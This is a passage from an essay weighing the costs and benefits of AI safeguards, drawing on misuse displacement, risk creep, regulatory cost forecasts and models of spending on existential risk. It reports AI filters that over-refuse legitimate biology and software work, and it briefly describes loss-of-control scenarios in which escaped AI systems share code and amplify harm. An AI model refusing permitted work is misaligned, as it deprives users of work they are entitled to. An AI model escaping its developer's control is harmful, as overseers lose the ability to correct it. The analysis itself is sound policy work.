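That example assumed complete displacement, meaning that every attacker who failed to get help from a guarded system moved to a less guarded one. In practice only some may move. If a share d of the blocked attackers switch to an equally capable unfiltered model, and the rest fall back on sources other than AI, filter A's yearly benefit is

$40m × (1 − d)

The filter is worth its $20m as long as fewer than half of them switch. A developer therefore can't justify dropping it just by showing that a weaker competitor exists.

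Williams and colleagues name three conditions that must hold for misuse risk to stay the same when a developer lowers its safeguards to a competitor's level. One is that attackers know about the competitor's model. This is questionable, because information about its dangerous abilities may not be public, and attackers may choose a better-known model instead. Another is that attackers can switch easily. They probably can in most cases, but someone used to a company's chatbot may find it hard to set up and run a downloaded model.

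The remaining condition is that attackers gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, since one model may be strong where the other is weak. Even a modest gain from combining them could justify the filter. Suppose all attackers already use the competitor's unfiltered model, which gives a 1.0% annual chance of the loss, and using both models would raise this to 1.35%. Filter A keeps four in seven attackers from using the second model, which lowers the chance by 0.2 percentage points. That reduction is worth $20m, so the filter breaks even.

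The developer also has to be right about its competitor's capabilities and safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was still determining whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger protections. Judging someone else's model is harder, because companies keep some safeguards secret and may exaggerate what their models can do. Competitive pressure makes a developer more likely to overestimate a competitor's capabilities or underestimate its safeguards, and either mistake will lead the developer to wrongly conclude that it can relax its own safeguards.

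Displacement matters much less for accidents, such as the bad health advice mentioned earlier. A user whom a safeguard protects from bad advice doesn't go looking for it from a competitor, so d is close to zero.

The competitor argument is also weak for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it. If a competitor's model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second model with the same independent chance raises the total to 1.99%. Williams and colleagues warn that several escaped systems might exchange code or amplify one another's harmful behaviour, which could raise the total further. Only a very dangerous competitor would make much difference to the value of a safeguard. Even if the competitor's model had a 50% chance of causing the event, and a second event would do no further harm, a safeguard that halved the developer's own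 1% chance would keep half its value, lowering the total by 0.25 percentage points instead of 0.5.

Courts may not accept the argument either. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who breathes in asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause his cancer. Each mine can truthfully claim that he would have fallen ill even without exposure there, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable. A developer that removes a safeguard to match a competitor has a further problem, because installing the safeguard showed that it knew about the risk.

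### Small increases that add up

Suppose developers take ten decisions in a row, each of which raises total risk by 5%, and call each increase negligible. Together, the decisions raise total risk by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), so an expected loss of $100m a year becomes $163m. Each developer may have estimated its own increase correctly, but it compared that increase with the risk just before its decision, which already included any earlier increases. Measured this way, the first and tenth decisions both raise risk by 5%, although the first adds $5m a year and the tenth nearly $8m.

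The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Tse and colleagues see the same danger in successive releases of open models, and advise developers to check periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. Standards can also fall quickly if every developer measures itself against the least careful one, because a single company that drops its safeguards then gives all the others a reason to relax theirs.

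OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor would slow this process but not stop it. If OpenAI's filter stopped 90% of attackers and a competitor's stopped 50%, OpenAI could lower its own to 51% and keep that promise, though it would still have to argue that the change didn't meaningfully increase overall risk. If another company's filter then stopped only 30%, OpenAI could lower its own again, to 31%.

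The Frontier Model Forum contrasts marginal risk with a fixed historical standard, under which developers would set the acceptable level of risk at one date, such as 2023, and never change it. If the limit were 20% above the starting level, the fourth successive increase of 5% would exceed it, since 1.05⁴ is about 1.22. Anthropic's current policy still partly follows this approach. For its threshold on models that could replace the few experts able to help develop new biological or chemical weapons, the policy suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

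A fixed standard also has drawbacks. According to the Forum, it could hold back the developers that follow it while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and those that follow it may be unable to sustain it without industry-wide or international rules. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment became much cheaper, for instance, total risk might exceed the limit even if no developer had changed anything.

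The two baselines suit different decisions, so choosing between them is partly unnecessary. A fixed standard is better for limiting total risk, because it counts every increase from the same starting point. Attackers' current alternatives are a better baseline for choosing a safeguard. At $163m, a fixed standard shows that the total is too high, but not whether filter A would reduce it. However, no single developer controls the total, so limiting it would require a regulator or another body to monitor all the developers and decide who has to do more.

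### What a temporary benefit is worth

Attackers' alternatives also improve with time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, RAND, 2026) models what happens after a developer first demonstrates a dangerous capability. Copying it usually gets cheaper as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and know-how spreads. In the model, people compare what the capability is worth to them with what it would cost to get. As the cost falls, more people find it worthwhile and the authorities have more people to stop, so controls can weaken even if the policy stays the same.

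Export controls and limits on cloud computing delay access to a capability by raising its cost. If the cost halves every year, a control that doubles it delays the date when any given buyer can afford the capability by one year, and a control that quadruples it delays that date by two. Such measures affect people who are close to deciding that the capability is worth its price. Those who value it at far more than the higher price will get it anyway. Sytsma's model is theoretical, so a government can't use it to estimate how long a delay a particular control would cause.

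Suppose none of the attackers whom filter A blocks can get an equally capable unfiltered model in the first year, but another quarter of them can each year after that. The filter's yearly benefit falls from $40m to $30m, $20m, $10m and finally zero. At $20m a year, a five-year contract costs $100m and prevents $100m of expected loss, so it only breaks even. But the first two years bring $70m of benefit for $40m, so the developer should buy the filter and stop paying for it after the third year, when the benefit falls below the cost. If the filter instead cost $60m to build and almost nothing to run, it would be worth having even though it would be useless by the fifth year.

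Developers of open models partly control when attackers gain an unfiltered alternative, because they choose when to publish the weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then gave more people access through its own servers, and finally published the weights. Each stage gave defenders some time with the model before attackers could run it without restrictions.

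Time is worth more if people use it to prepare. Sytsma recommends working on defences further along the path to harm, especially control of the specific inputs needed to turn an AI capability into a harm. These inputs may stay scarce after the models are widely available. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check which sequences their customers request.

Suppose a control keeps a dangerous capability from attackers for two years and then fails completely. The expected loss is $30m a year while attackers lack the capability and $100m a year once they have it. Better defences would cut the $100m to $50m, but they take two years to build.

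| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control, work on defences starts at once | $100m | $100m | $50m | $50m | $50m | $350m |
| Control, work on defences starts at once | $30m | $30m | $50m | $50m | $50m | $210m |
| Control, work on defences starts when it fails | $30m | $30m | $100m | $100m | $50m | $310m |

The control prevents $140m of expected loss if defenders start work at once, but only $40m if they wait until it fails. If the control reassures defenders enough that they wait, it loses $100m of its value.

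## What do safeguards cost, and who pays?

So far, we have assumed that filter A costs a flat $20m a year. A real filter would have several kinds of cost, and some would never appear in the developer's accounts because other people bear them.

### The kinds of cost

Computing is the easiest cost to measure. OpenAI's monitoring system, for example, adds 20% overhead for as long as it runs. But when chips are scarce, their price understates the cost of using them. If a filter runs on $10m worth of chips that would otherwise have earned the developer $15m from customers, its opportunity cost (the value of the best alternative use) is $15m.

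A safeguard can also make the product worse. Requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 go to a less capable model when a classifier detects certain subjects. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers who learned of this at its June 2026 launch. The user loses little on an easy question but a lot on a problem that only the better model can solve.

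Many blocked requests are harmless. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut biology-related handovers by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The classifier still catches virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic says professional biologists and drug developers can't yet use Fable 5 for their work. The loss to users probably fell by less than 85%, because one blocked drug project could be worth more than thousands of questions about lab results.

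A count of refusals doesn't show how many were mistakes. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* therefore tests 52 models on 144 harmless biology prompts, which a model should always answer, separately from the prompts it should refuse. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a company blog post, reports that systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than questions with a hidden biosecurity risk. A filter that behaves like that hinders legitimate research and may prevent little harm. Outside biology, SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes blocks on conversations about ordinary software development and on teaching materials for computer security.

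Safeguards prevent outsiders from doing some research they could do before. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist whose lab wanted to answer the Nigerian government's call for Lassa fever vaccines asks what happens when safeguards against biological harm also restrict work against disease. When Anthropic reported its own results in *Claude accelerates protein design*, obtained partly with its restricted Mythos models, its most capable model blocked such tasks for other people. Scientists can now apply for access to advanced capabilities through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The application may still be a serious obstacle for a small lab. The loss is hard to measure because nobody knows what the blocked research would have found.

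Estimates of a safeguard's cost can easily leave out staff time. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for its biology classifier, consulting experts and retraining the classifier, but published no figure for the labour. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that developers release a small "analog" of each frontier model for outside safety research. They put the cost at $92,759, or about 0.1% of the budget for training a frontier model, but they count only computing time and hosting. If three engineers worked on the release for two months at $25,000 a month each, they would add $150,000 and more than double the total, though it would still be a tiny sum for a frontier developer.

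It helps to separate one-off costs from recurring ones. Training the analog model is a one-off cost for each frontier model, so a developer that releases four frontier models a year pays it four times. False refusals recur, but they can become rarer as developers improve their classifiers. In cybersecurity, the safeguards in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* block 60% fewer harmless requests than earlier ones did, partly because the company now allows users to search for software vulnerabilities. A filter's costs in its first few months may therefore be a poor guide to its costs over several years.

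### Can the safety tax be small?

The extra cost or lost performance caused by a safeguard is often called a safety tax. The usual worry is that a developer that has a high safety tax will lose customers to one that doesn't. In his June 2026 post *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Ozzie Gooen replies that this assumes the tax applies to everything the developer's systems do. He thinks developers could get most of the safety benefit by using expensive, very safe AI agents only for tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which he puts at fewer than 1% of all tasks.

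If a share f of the work costs k times as much as before, total cost rises by

f × (k − 1)

If a safeguard makes work 100 times as expensive, using it on 0.1% of the work raises the total cost by about 10%. Using it on 1% raises the total by 99%, so a share of "under 1%" isn't always small enough. These percentages are shares of computing, which may be larger than shares of tasks because critical tasks, such as developing a new frontier model, may be unusually long. If 0.1% of tasks use 1% of the computing, the total cost still nearly doubles.

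Gooen suggests two ways to find the critical tasks. One is to recognise them as they arrive, which requires a very accurate detector. Suppose a system handles a million tasks of equal size, 1,000 of them critical, and a detector catches 90% of the critical tasks but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then sends 900 critical tasks and 9,990 ordinary ones to the expensive agents, and total cost rises by 108%, compared with 10% if the detector made no mistakes. The rise would stay below 20% only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one ordinary task in 900. It would still miss 100 critical tasks, and running it on all million tasks would add to the cost.

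The other way is to design the work so that critical actions can happen only in a few places. Companies already do this with money: a few trusted employees have access to the bank account, and everyone else sends them requests. This is the more promising way to prevent accidents, because a company usually knows which database or training run it must not lose. It is less useful against misuse. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and an attacker could also split a project into steps that each look harmless. Gooen concedes that the argument fails if risk is spread too widely across tasks, though he doesn't expect it to be.

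A safeguard that is a small burden on average can still be a heavy one for a few people. Most users hardly noticed Fable 5's biology filter, but biologists lost nearly all the benefit of the new model.

### An official estimate and its fate

Laws add compliance costs, such as audits, records and legal advice. In 2024 California proposed privacy rules that covered automated decision-making, the use of software to make significant decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) estimated that the rules would cost about 52,000 businesses $3.5bn in the first year and an average of $1.0bn a year after that. This is about $67,000 per business in the first year and an average of $19,000 in each later year.

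| Part of the rules | First-year cost | Later cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0bn | $308m to $615m |
| Automated decision-making | $835m | $125m to $250m |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369m | None listed |
| Risk assessments | $207m | $31m to $62m |

Automated decision-making accounts for about $835m of the $3.5bn first-year cost, so quoting $3.5bn as the cost of an AI rule overstates it about fourfold. The $835m is a midpoint in a range from $358m to $1.4bn.

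The agency also expected benefits averaging almost $19bn a year over ten years, all from a reduction in cybercrime that it attributed to the audits and risk assessments. It couldn't find reliable data to put a value on the benefits to consumers, such as less discrimination, so the part of the package that dealt most directly with AI had an estimated cost but no estimated benefit.

Business groups criticized the proposal. CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) cited projected job losses peaking at 126,000 in 2030, and claimed that the expected benefits rested on an arithmetical error and speculative assumptions. The agency then narrowed the rules. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, it deleted the definition of artificial intelligence and chose to phase in the audits until 2030. It also dropped a requirement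 that companies explain in their risk assessments how their safeguards address the harms they identify. That change reduces paperwork, but it also removes the information needed to judge whether a safeguard is worth having.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's board adopted its rules on automated decision-making, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits in July 2025. By then, their projected ten-year cost had fallen from $10bn to $4.8bn, according to IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules*. The actual cost is still unknown. Some duties began in January 2026 (Francis and Gluck, 2025, *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*), but the deadline for complying with the automated decision-making rules is January 2027 and the deadline for the first audits is April 2028, according to the National Law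 Review.

### How accurate are cost forecasts?

Older rules offer some evidence on how accurate such forecasts are. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared regulators' forecasts for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, with later studies of their actual costs. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

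For rules from the two main American agencies for the environment and workplace safety, forecasts of unit costs, such as the cost per ton of pollution avoided, were too low about as often as too high. Total costs came in below forecast largely because the rules achieved less than expected, so the lower totals don't mean that regulators generally exaggerate the cost of safety. In a draft with the same title, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) give the example of a 1976 standard for coke ovens. Industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because many companies didn't fully comply.

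Suppose a developer expects filter A to cost $20m a year and provide $40m in benefits, but spends only $12m. If its engineers found a cheaper way to run the filter, the benefit is still $40m. If it ran the filter on only 60% of requests, the benefit falls to $24m at best, and to much less if attackers learn which requests go unchecked. The developer spends $8m less than forecast in both cases, but the net benefit rises only in the first.

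Engineers do find cheaper methods. Early industry estimates for cutting sulphur dioxide from American power plants reached $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s companies could buy a permit to emit a ton for about $150. Cleaning equipment worked better than expected, and plants could burn more low-sulphur coal. Cost forecasts were consistently too high for rules like this one, which gave companies a financial incentive to cut pollution and let them choose how. An AI rule that limits successful attacks may therefore be cheaper than one that requires a particular filter.

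Regulators also soften rules late in the process and don't always update their cost estimates. California's agency did update its figure, but someone who later compares the original $10bn with the actual cost could easily conclude that the forecasters were wrong, when part of the difference came from a change in the rules.

Newer evidence points the same way but less strongly. *Retrospective analysis of US federal environmental regulation* made 34 comparisons and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. The evidence is also limited. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed studies of 13 major environmental rules and found only a few that provided information about total cost.

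Most forecasts leave out some of the costs that critics of AI regulation worry about most, such as distracted managers, discouraged investment and slower innovation. Harrington and colleagues cite economic models in which the long-run cost of regulation to society is 30 to 50% higher than direct spending on compliance. At those rates, Filter A would cost $26m to $30m and still pass the basic test. But the models cover American regulation as a whole, most of which applies to established industries, and slower innovation could matter more in AI.

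Government-funded projects tend to go over budget. An agency and its contractors both want the project to go ahead, so neither has much reason to correct a low estimate, whereas a regulated company will complain if the forecast of its costs is too low. A state-run centre for testing AI models could therefore easily cost more than forecast, even if private compliance costs less than forecast.

### Can the cost of compliance kill people?

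The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that opposes much regulation, asks in *Important question* how many people new AI regulations will kill. It argues that compliance costs reduce people's incomes, and that people with less money spend less on things that protect them, such as home security and healthier living. It estimates that every $75m of lost income causes one death, so a rule that costs more than $75m per life saved would kill more people than it saves.

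Its example is a rule that costs $1bn today and saves 50 lives in five years. If every $75m of lost income causes one death, the cost causes about 13 deaths, so the rule saves a net 37 lives. But the institute assumes that $750m of the money would otherwise have gone into investments growing at 7% a year, while the income loss that causes one death grows at 2% a year. It concludes that after about ten years the lost wealth would cause 50 deaths, cancelling out the lives saved.

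That date doesn't follow from the institute's own assumptions. After ten years, the $750m would have grown to about $1.48bn, and adding the other $250m gives $1.73bn. By then one death would correspond to about $91m of lost income, so the total would correspond to 19 deaths. It wouldn't reach 50 deaths until about year 33.

The estimate of later deaths also depends on compounding investments for decades while apparently leaving out anything the 50 people saved by the rule would earn or invest. The institute acknowledges that the $75m figure is uncertain too. If $20m of lost income caused one death, the rule would immediately cause 50 deaths, as many as it prevents. The true figure should also depend on who pays, because a family that has to skip a doctor's visit is in more danger than a shareholder whose dividend shrinks.

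If lower incomes cause deaths, higher incomes must prevent them. At one death per $75m, the original $10bn cost of California's rules would cause about 133 deaths over ten years. But the agency expected businesses to save almost $190bn from reduced cybercrime over the same period, which would prevent about 2,500 deaths. CalChamber criticized the benefit estimate, but even if the agency overestimated the savings tenfold, the rules would prevent more deaths than they caused.

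The effect is plausible, and it counts against extremely expensive measures, such as those in Tengs and Graham's list that cost over $10bn per year of life saved. But it provides a less strict test than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose the $10bn catastrophe consists entirely of 1,000 deaths, each valued at $10m. Filter B prevents one expected death a year for $20m, so it fails the basic test, but its cost is far below the institute's limit of $75m. Adding the induced deaths to the filter's cost would count part of that cost twice, because the $20m already covers the value of everything people would have bought with the money, including protection.

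### Why the developer's sum differs from society's

In the opening example, the developer expected to bear only a quarter of the losses from any catastrophe, so filter A was worth $10m to the developer and $40m to society. The developer doesn't bear all the costs either. Suppose filter A's $20m cost consists of $12m in computing and $8m in the value of useful answers that the filter blocks. If the developer would have earned $2m from those answers, it bears $14m of the cost and users bear the other $6m.

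The same developer might consider a filter against embarrassing answers. It costs $1m to run and blocks useful answers worth another $8m, again including $2m of the developer's revenue. It prevents $2m of real harm and spares the developer bad publicity that would have driven $5m of business to competitors. Society doesn't gain that $5m, because competitors would have received it.

| | Developer | Society |
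|---|---|---|
| Filter A: benefit | $10m | $40m |
| Filter A: cost | $14m | $20m |
| Filter A: net | −$4m | +$20m |
| Embarrassment filter: benefit | $5m | $2m |
| Embarrassment filter: cost | $3m | $9m |
| Embarrassment filter: net | +$2m | −$7m |

A developer that considers only its own finances would reject the filter that society needs and buy the one that society would be better off without, so it can spend too little on preventing catastrophe and too much on avoiding bad publicity. Gooen hopes that customers will choose expensive, safe agents for their most important tasks, but this would only partly solve the problem, because a bank that will pay to protect its own database has less reason to pay to protect strangers.

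Market pressure can still produce some safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money through its reputation or a fine. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit sold is

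a + b / N^β

where N is the effective amount of safety data, a is the cost with perfect training, and b and β describe how costly accidents are without extra training and how quickly training reduces them. If β is 0.5, a firm needs four times as much data to halve its accident costs.

Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs and helps it win business from competitors, but much of that advantage cancels out when every firm invests. The provider may invest too little, because its work benefits every firm and bargaining gives it only part of the gain. More competition doesn't always increase safety, because it also reduces the profits that make the investment worthwhile.

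The firms can even invest more in safety than is best for what Tsoy calls market welfare, which consists of the industry's profits and what consumers gain from the products. If the products are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), this happens with as few as three firms. But market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so a level of safety that is too high by this measure may be too low once that harm is counted.

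In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards never reduce total safety investment, whereas in the earlier model weak standards for the second company could reduce it. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to the earlier model's simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. Strict standards still reduce profits and could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidizing the provider would prevent that, but taxpayers or the firms would have to pay for it.

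Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk, and his results probably don't extend to it. Small accidents are frequent enough for firms to learn what they cost and for customers to notice which chatbot is safer. A catastrophe may never have happened before, and it may cost more than the company is worth. A developer worth $2bn can pay at most a fifth of a $10bn loss. Even if courts always held it fully liable, filter A would save it no more than $8m a year in expected losses, less than the $12m it would spend on computing alone.

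## How can costs be weighed against a catastrophe of unknown probability?

Filter A was known to cut the annual chance of a $10bn loss from 1.0% to 0.6%. Nobody has figures that reliable for the worst outcomes people fear from AI, including human extinction. One response is to do the calculation anyway, using the best available guesses.

### What a 1% risk of death is worth

The calculation requires a dollar value for saving a life. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10m, known as the value of a statistical life (VSL). In an example from the newsletter Platypus Economics, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10m to prevent, on average, one death. The newsletter also applies the figure to airbags, which cost Americans about $6bn a year and save about 5,000 lives. That is $1.2m per life, far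 below $10m, so airbags are worth their cost by this measure.

At the same rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10m, or $100,000 a person. That is more than the United States produces per person in a year, about $86,000. People would need several years to pay it, and their paying $100 to avoid a tiny risk doesn't prove that they would pay this much to avoid a larger one. Spread over ten years, $100,000 a person comes to about 12% of GDP a year, and spending that much would be worthwhile only if it removed the whole 1% risk.

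### Jones's model of how much to spend

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, turned this reasoning into a model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it less likely to kill everyone. According to Platypus Economics, he wrote the paper before going on leave to work at Anthropic.

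Jones starts from the COVID-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, so the comparison shows only that societies sometimes accept costs of this size.

In the model, people can spend a share s of GDP each year for T years. At the end of that time, either everyone dies or everyone lives out a normal life. The risk that remains is

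δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(sT)]

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable part that one full year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline case δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Jones lowers the VSL from $10m to $7.5m, because people will have ten fewer years to live by the time the danger arrives, and discounts the future by about 1% a year. He gives no weight to future generations. People spend until another dollar would be worth more to them as consumption than as protection.

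| Case | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| VSL of $5m | 8.3% | 0.78% |
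| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best budget is largest when spending is moderately effective at reducing the risk. If spending is very effective, a smaller budget achieves most of the possible reduction, and if it is ineffective enough, the best budget is zero. In the model, the best budget is zero if spending is five times less effective than in the baseline, or if the initial risk is 0.1%.

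Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including an initial risk from 0 to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he said he couldn't give an exact figure but that the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now."

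These percentages look too high, even on the paper's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years' GDP. Jones calculates that people would pay only 0.6 years' GDP to eliminate all the removable risk. The spending eliminates two-thirds of it, which is worth 0.4 years' GDP, so the cost is about four times the benefit. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model counts the risk reduction from ten years of safety spending but only one year of lost consumption.

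If the model included the cost of all ten years of spending and kept the other baseline inputs, the best budget would be zero for initial risks below about 2.4%. The budgets of 8.3%, 15.8% and 23.2% would then be right for initial risks of 5%, 10% and 20%, ten times the risks in the table. That still supports a lot of spending for anyone who accepts the estimates in the survey Jones cites, where more than 2,500 AI researchers gave a median of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Counting one future generation as Jones does would justify spending about 5% of GDP even at an initial risk of 1%.

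Someone who puts the risk at 1% and counts only people alive today can still favor spending, but only if they believe the first dollars reduce risk more than Jones's model assumes. In the model's baseline case, spending 1% of American GDP once, or about $310bn, eliminates only 0.7% of the removable risk. That risk is a 0.5% chance of death for 340 million people, so eliminating all of it would be worth $17tn at $10m a life. The $310bn would pay for itself if it eliminated about 2% of the removable risk. Jones assumes how effective spending is and doesn't estimate it from evidence, so whether the spending is worthwhile depends on which measures it would fund.

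### Does the case depend on future generations?

The argument that cutting the chance of extinction is worth almost any cost is prominent in longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a leading moral priority. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, say democracies can't base policy on this argument, because doing so would impose extreme costs on people alive today. They also argue that governments don't need it, because standard cost-benefit analysis already implies spending much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

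An advantage of the ordinary method is that it sets a limit on spending. If the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $10m each, cutting the chance that everyone dies by 0.1 percentage points is worth $3.4tn. A programme that achieves this for $400bn is well worth the money, and one that costs $5tn is too expensive. But the calculation only helps if someone can defend the 0.1-point estimate, and the case for spending "much more" is no stronger than that estimate.

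### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject such estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory of how the event comes about. Extinction caused by AI has neither. That leaves only the judgement of forecasters, and nobody can check their skill at predicting an event that has never happened. The survey that Jones cites gives this view some support, because asking the question differently can move the median from 5% to 10%. In the corrected model, that change nearly doubles the best budget, from 8.3% to 15.8% of GDP.

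The usual reply is that refusing to name a probability doesn't avoid the decision. A government that turns down a $10bn programme against a $1tn loss is acting as if the programme would lower the probability by less than one percentage point. That is true, but it doesn't make any particular estimate more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor still favor acting, through policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Their objection works well against Jones's precise percentages, but less well against a measure that is worth its cost at every probability that informed people defend.

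A democratically chosen limit on risk, which Khlaaf and West favor, doesn't by itself solve the problem of an unknown probability. Britain's limit for large accidents, for example, is 1 in 5,000 a year. If credible estimates of a risk run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, nobody can tell whether it exceeds that limit, so someone must also decide who has to prove that it does or doesn't.

### Fat tails

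The size of the loss is also uncertain, and this can make the expected loss infinite. Martin Weitzman showed this for climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), using distributions with "fat tails", in which the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets bigger. If it falls more slowly than the harm to people's welfare grows, the worst cases dominate the expected loss, and there is no limit to what society should pay to avoid them.

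Suppose there is a 1% annual chance of a loss above $1bn, and that chance falls a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in the threshold. Losses between $1bn and $10bn then contribute $18m a year to the expected loss, those between $10bn and $100bn contribute $1.8m, and larger ones add very little. If the chance falls only tenfold each time, each range contributes about $23m, and the total grows without limit as larger losses are included.

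In practice there is a largest possible loss. Valuing all eight billion people alive at $10m each puts it at $80,000tn. Counting only losses up to that ceiling, the second distribution gives an expected loss of about $180m a year, and a ceiling ten times higher would add only $23m. Weitzman used a ceiling of this kind, based on something like the value of a statistical life for the whole of civilization. The choice of ceiling matters more if each tenfold increase in the loss makes it only about three times less likely. The expected loss up to the same ceiling is then about $89bn a year, and raising the ceiling tenfold triples it.

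Fat tails are a good reason to distrust an analysis that covers only typical accidents. They don't justify unlimited spending, because a safeguard is worth only the expected loss it removes. A filter that catches clumsy fraud may do nothing to prevent the largest losses, however much they add to the total expected loss.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If the possible loss is large enough, almost any safeguard seems worth its cost. If everyone in the United States died, the loss would be $3,400tn. A $20m safeguard would break even if it lowered the probability of those deaths by 1 in 170 million. No test could detect an effect that small, so anyone who wants money could claim it. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

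Airbags save about 17 lives for every $20m spent, so a $20m safeguard would have to cut the chance of the catastrophe by 1 in 20 million to do as much good. That is still a very small reduction. A stronger objection is that a measure with no demonstrated effect might just as easily raise the risk by that much, for instance by taking engineers away from a better filter. Without evidence that it is more likely to lower the risk than raise it, there is no reason to count its effect as a benefit. Someone who proposes a safeguard should have to explain how it would work and show in tests that it does.

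Some people would ignore any probability below a certain level, but a developer could then divide one serious risk into many small ones and ignore them all. The objection to acting on tiny probabilities also has limited relevance to people who worry about AI, since few of them think the chance of disaster is as low as 1 in 170 million. Jones's baseline of 1% is about an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, and few people think it is irrational to wear a seat belt.

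### Working backwards from the cost

When nobody can estimate a safeguard's benefit, an analyst can start from its cost and work out how large the benefit would have to be. This is break-even analysis. The required fall in probability is the cost divided by the loss:

p₀ − p₁ = C / L

To break even, a $10bn programme against a $1tn loss must cut the probability of that loss by one percentage point. The analyst then asks whether a cut that large is plausible. This depends partly on how likely the loss was to begin with, because a programme can't remove more risk than there is.

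| Chance of the $1tn loss without the programme | Share of the risk that the programme must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Impossible |
| 1% | All of it |
| 2% | Half |
| 5% | A fifth |
| 20% | A twentieth |

Two people who disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 20% might both think the programme would remove a quarter of the risk. They can then agree to fund it without settling their disagreement. If they think it would remove a tenth, the disagreement affects the decision, and they know which question to study next.

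RAND's *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* applies the method to public spending. A Society Speaks discussion page about the study, *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), describes it as a test of whether a major national investment could be justified across various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. The benefits matter because this kind of research can be worth its cost even if it prevents no catastrophe. If more trustworthy AI systems saved businesses $4bn in ordinary errors, the $10bn programme would have to cut the probability of the $1tn loss by only 0.6 percentage points to break even.

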